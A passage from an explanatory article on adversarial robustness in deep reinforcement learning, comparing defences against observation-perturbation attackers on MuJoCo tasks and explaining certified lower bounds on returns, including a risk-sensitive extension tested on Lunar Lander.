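A training curve usually shows the return without an attack. It can level off while the policy remains completely vulnerable, as with the best unattacked policy in the switching example. Scores against the latest training attacker can also mislead. In the ATLA cycle, the agent earns the full return after each of its turns, and the next attacker reduces this to 0.

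In their two 2026 papers, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou trained 2,328 attackers with different settings against each agent, compared with 30 to 216 in the earlier studies they cite. They trained all agents for two million steps with the same network size. The table gives scores without an attack and under the strongest attacker.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
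| Smoothness penalty | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
| WocaR critic alone | 5666 / −89 | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 |
| WocaR with smoothness penalty | 4786 / 4397 | 3147 / 1151 | 4800 / 4444 |
| ATLA alone | 5401 / 343 | 3261 / 869 | 6132 / 222 |
| RaC-SA | 4983 / 4802 | 2276 / 1074 | 5763 / 3866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5903 / 3728 | 2617 / 1487 | 5585 / 4644 |
| Advis | 4781 / 4111 | 2600 / 1569 | 4627 / 2155 |

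On Walker2d, the WocaR critic alone had the highest score without an attack and the lowest under attack. Adding the smoothness penalty raised its worst score from 185 to 4444, so much of the protection in earlier combined results may have come from the penalty. No method was best on all three tasks.

Andam and colleagues also show why a few attackers aren't enough to test a defence. They trained 432 PA-AD attackers with different settings against each of six defences, and found little overlap between the strongest 5% for each defence. Settings that defeat one defence may therefore fail against another. An agent that does well on average can still fail badly against a few attackers, so Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum score, or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers.

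Even thousands of failed attacks wouldn't prove a policy safe. An untested attacker might lower the score further, so the lowest measured score is only an upper bound on the true worst-case score, apart from sampling error.

### Certificates for finished policies

A certificate can give a lower bound on the policy's return under any permitted attack. This bound holds even if training hasn't converged. Certificates differ in what they bound, however. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* bounds the network's Q-values under attack, and these may differ from the actual returns.

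Other methods smooth the policy by adding random noise to every observation. A small attack then changes the distribution of noisy observations only slightly. CROP, introduced by Wu, Li and colleagues in 2022, uses this to certify total rewards and to certify that such an attack can't change the action in a given state. ReCePS, introduced by Mu and colleagues in 2024, certifies the total reward by solving a convex optimization problem.

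Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended ReCePS to agents that dislike variable returns. They replace the expected return with

$$U_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta G}\big],\qquad\beta<0,$$

where $G$ is the total reward of an episode. If $G$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its mean is 0.5, but $U_\beta$ is 0.426 at $\beta=-0.6$.

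Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and an attack shifts the first observation by at most $\varepsilon$. The total variation distance between the noisy observations with and without the attack is at most

$$2\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The distributions of whole episodes differ by no more than this, because everything after the first observation follows the same rules. The method then finds the lowest utility among all episode distributions within this distance. It estimates the answer from simulated episodes and subtracts a margin for sampling error, so the certificate holds with 99% confidence.

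In the Lunar Lander experiment, $\sigma$ was 0.05. The distance limit is 0.383 for an attack of size 0.05 and 0.954 for one of size 0.2. For a return scaled from 0 to 1, the second limit allows the expected return to fall by as much as 0.954, so it guarantees very little.

The attack size here is a budget for the whole episode, whereas an SA-MDP attacker gets a new budget at every step. Li, Panda and Xiang assume that the attacker uses the whole budget on the first observation, following Kumar, Levine and Feizi, who showed that their certificate only needs to cover this case. An attacker who shifts each of 1,000 observations by 0.01 uses a total Euclidean budget of about 0.316. At $\sigma=0.05$, the distance limit is then 0.998, which leaves almost no guarantee.

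On Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine replacement problem, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified returns than risk-neutral ones, especially for large attacks. But too much risk aversion lowered these returns. On Lunar Lander, the certificates improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and worsened at −0.8. The machine problem suggests that caution helps because the agent repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in its observed condition is less likely to delay a necessary repair. An overly cautious agent, however, pays for too many repairs.
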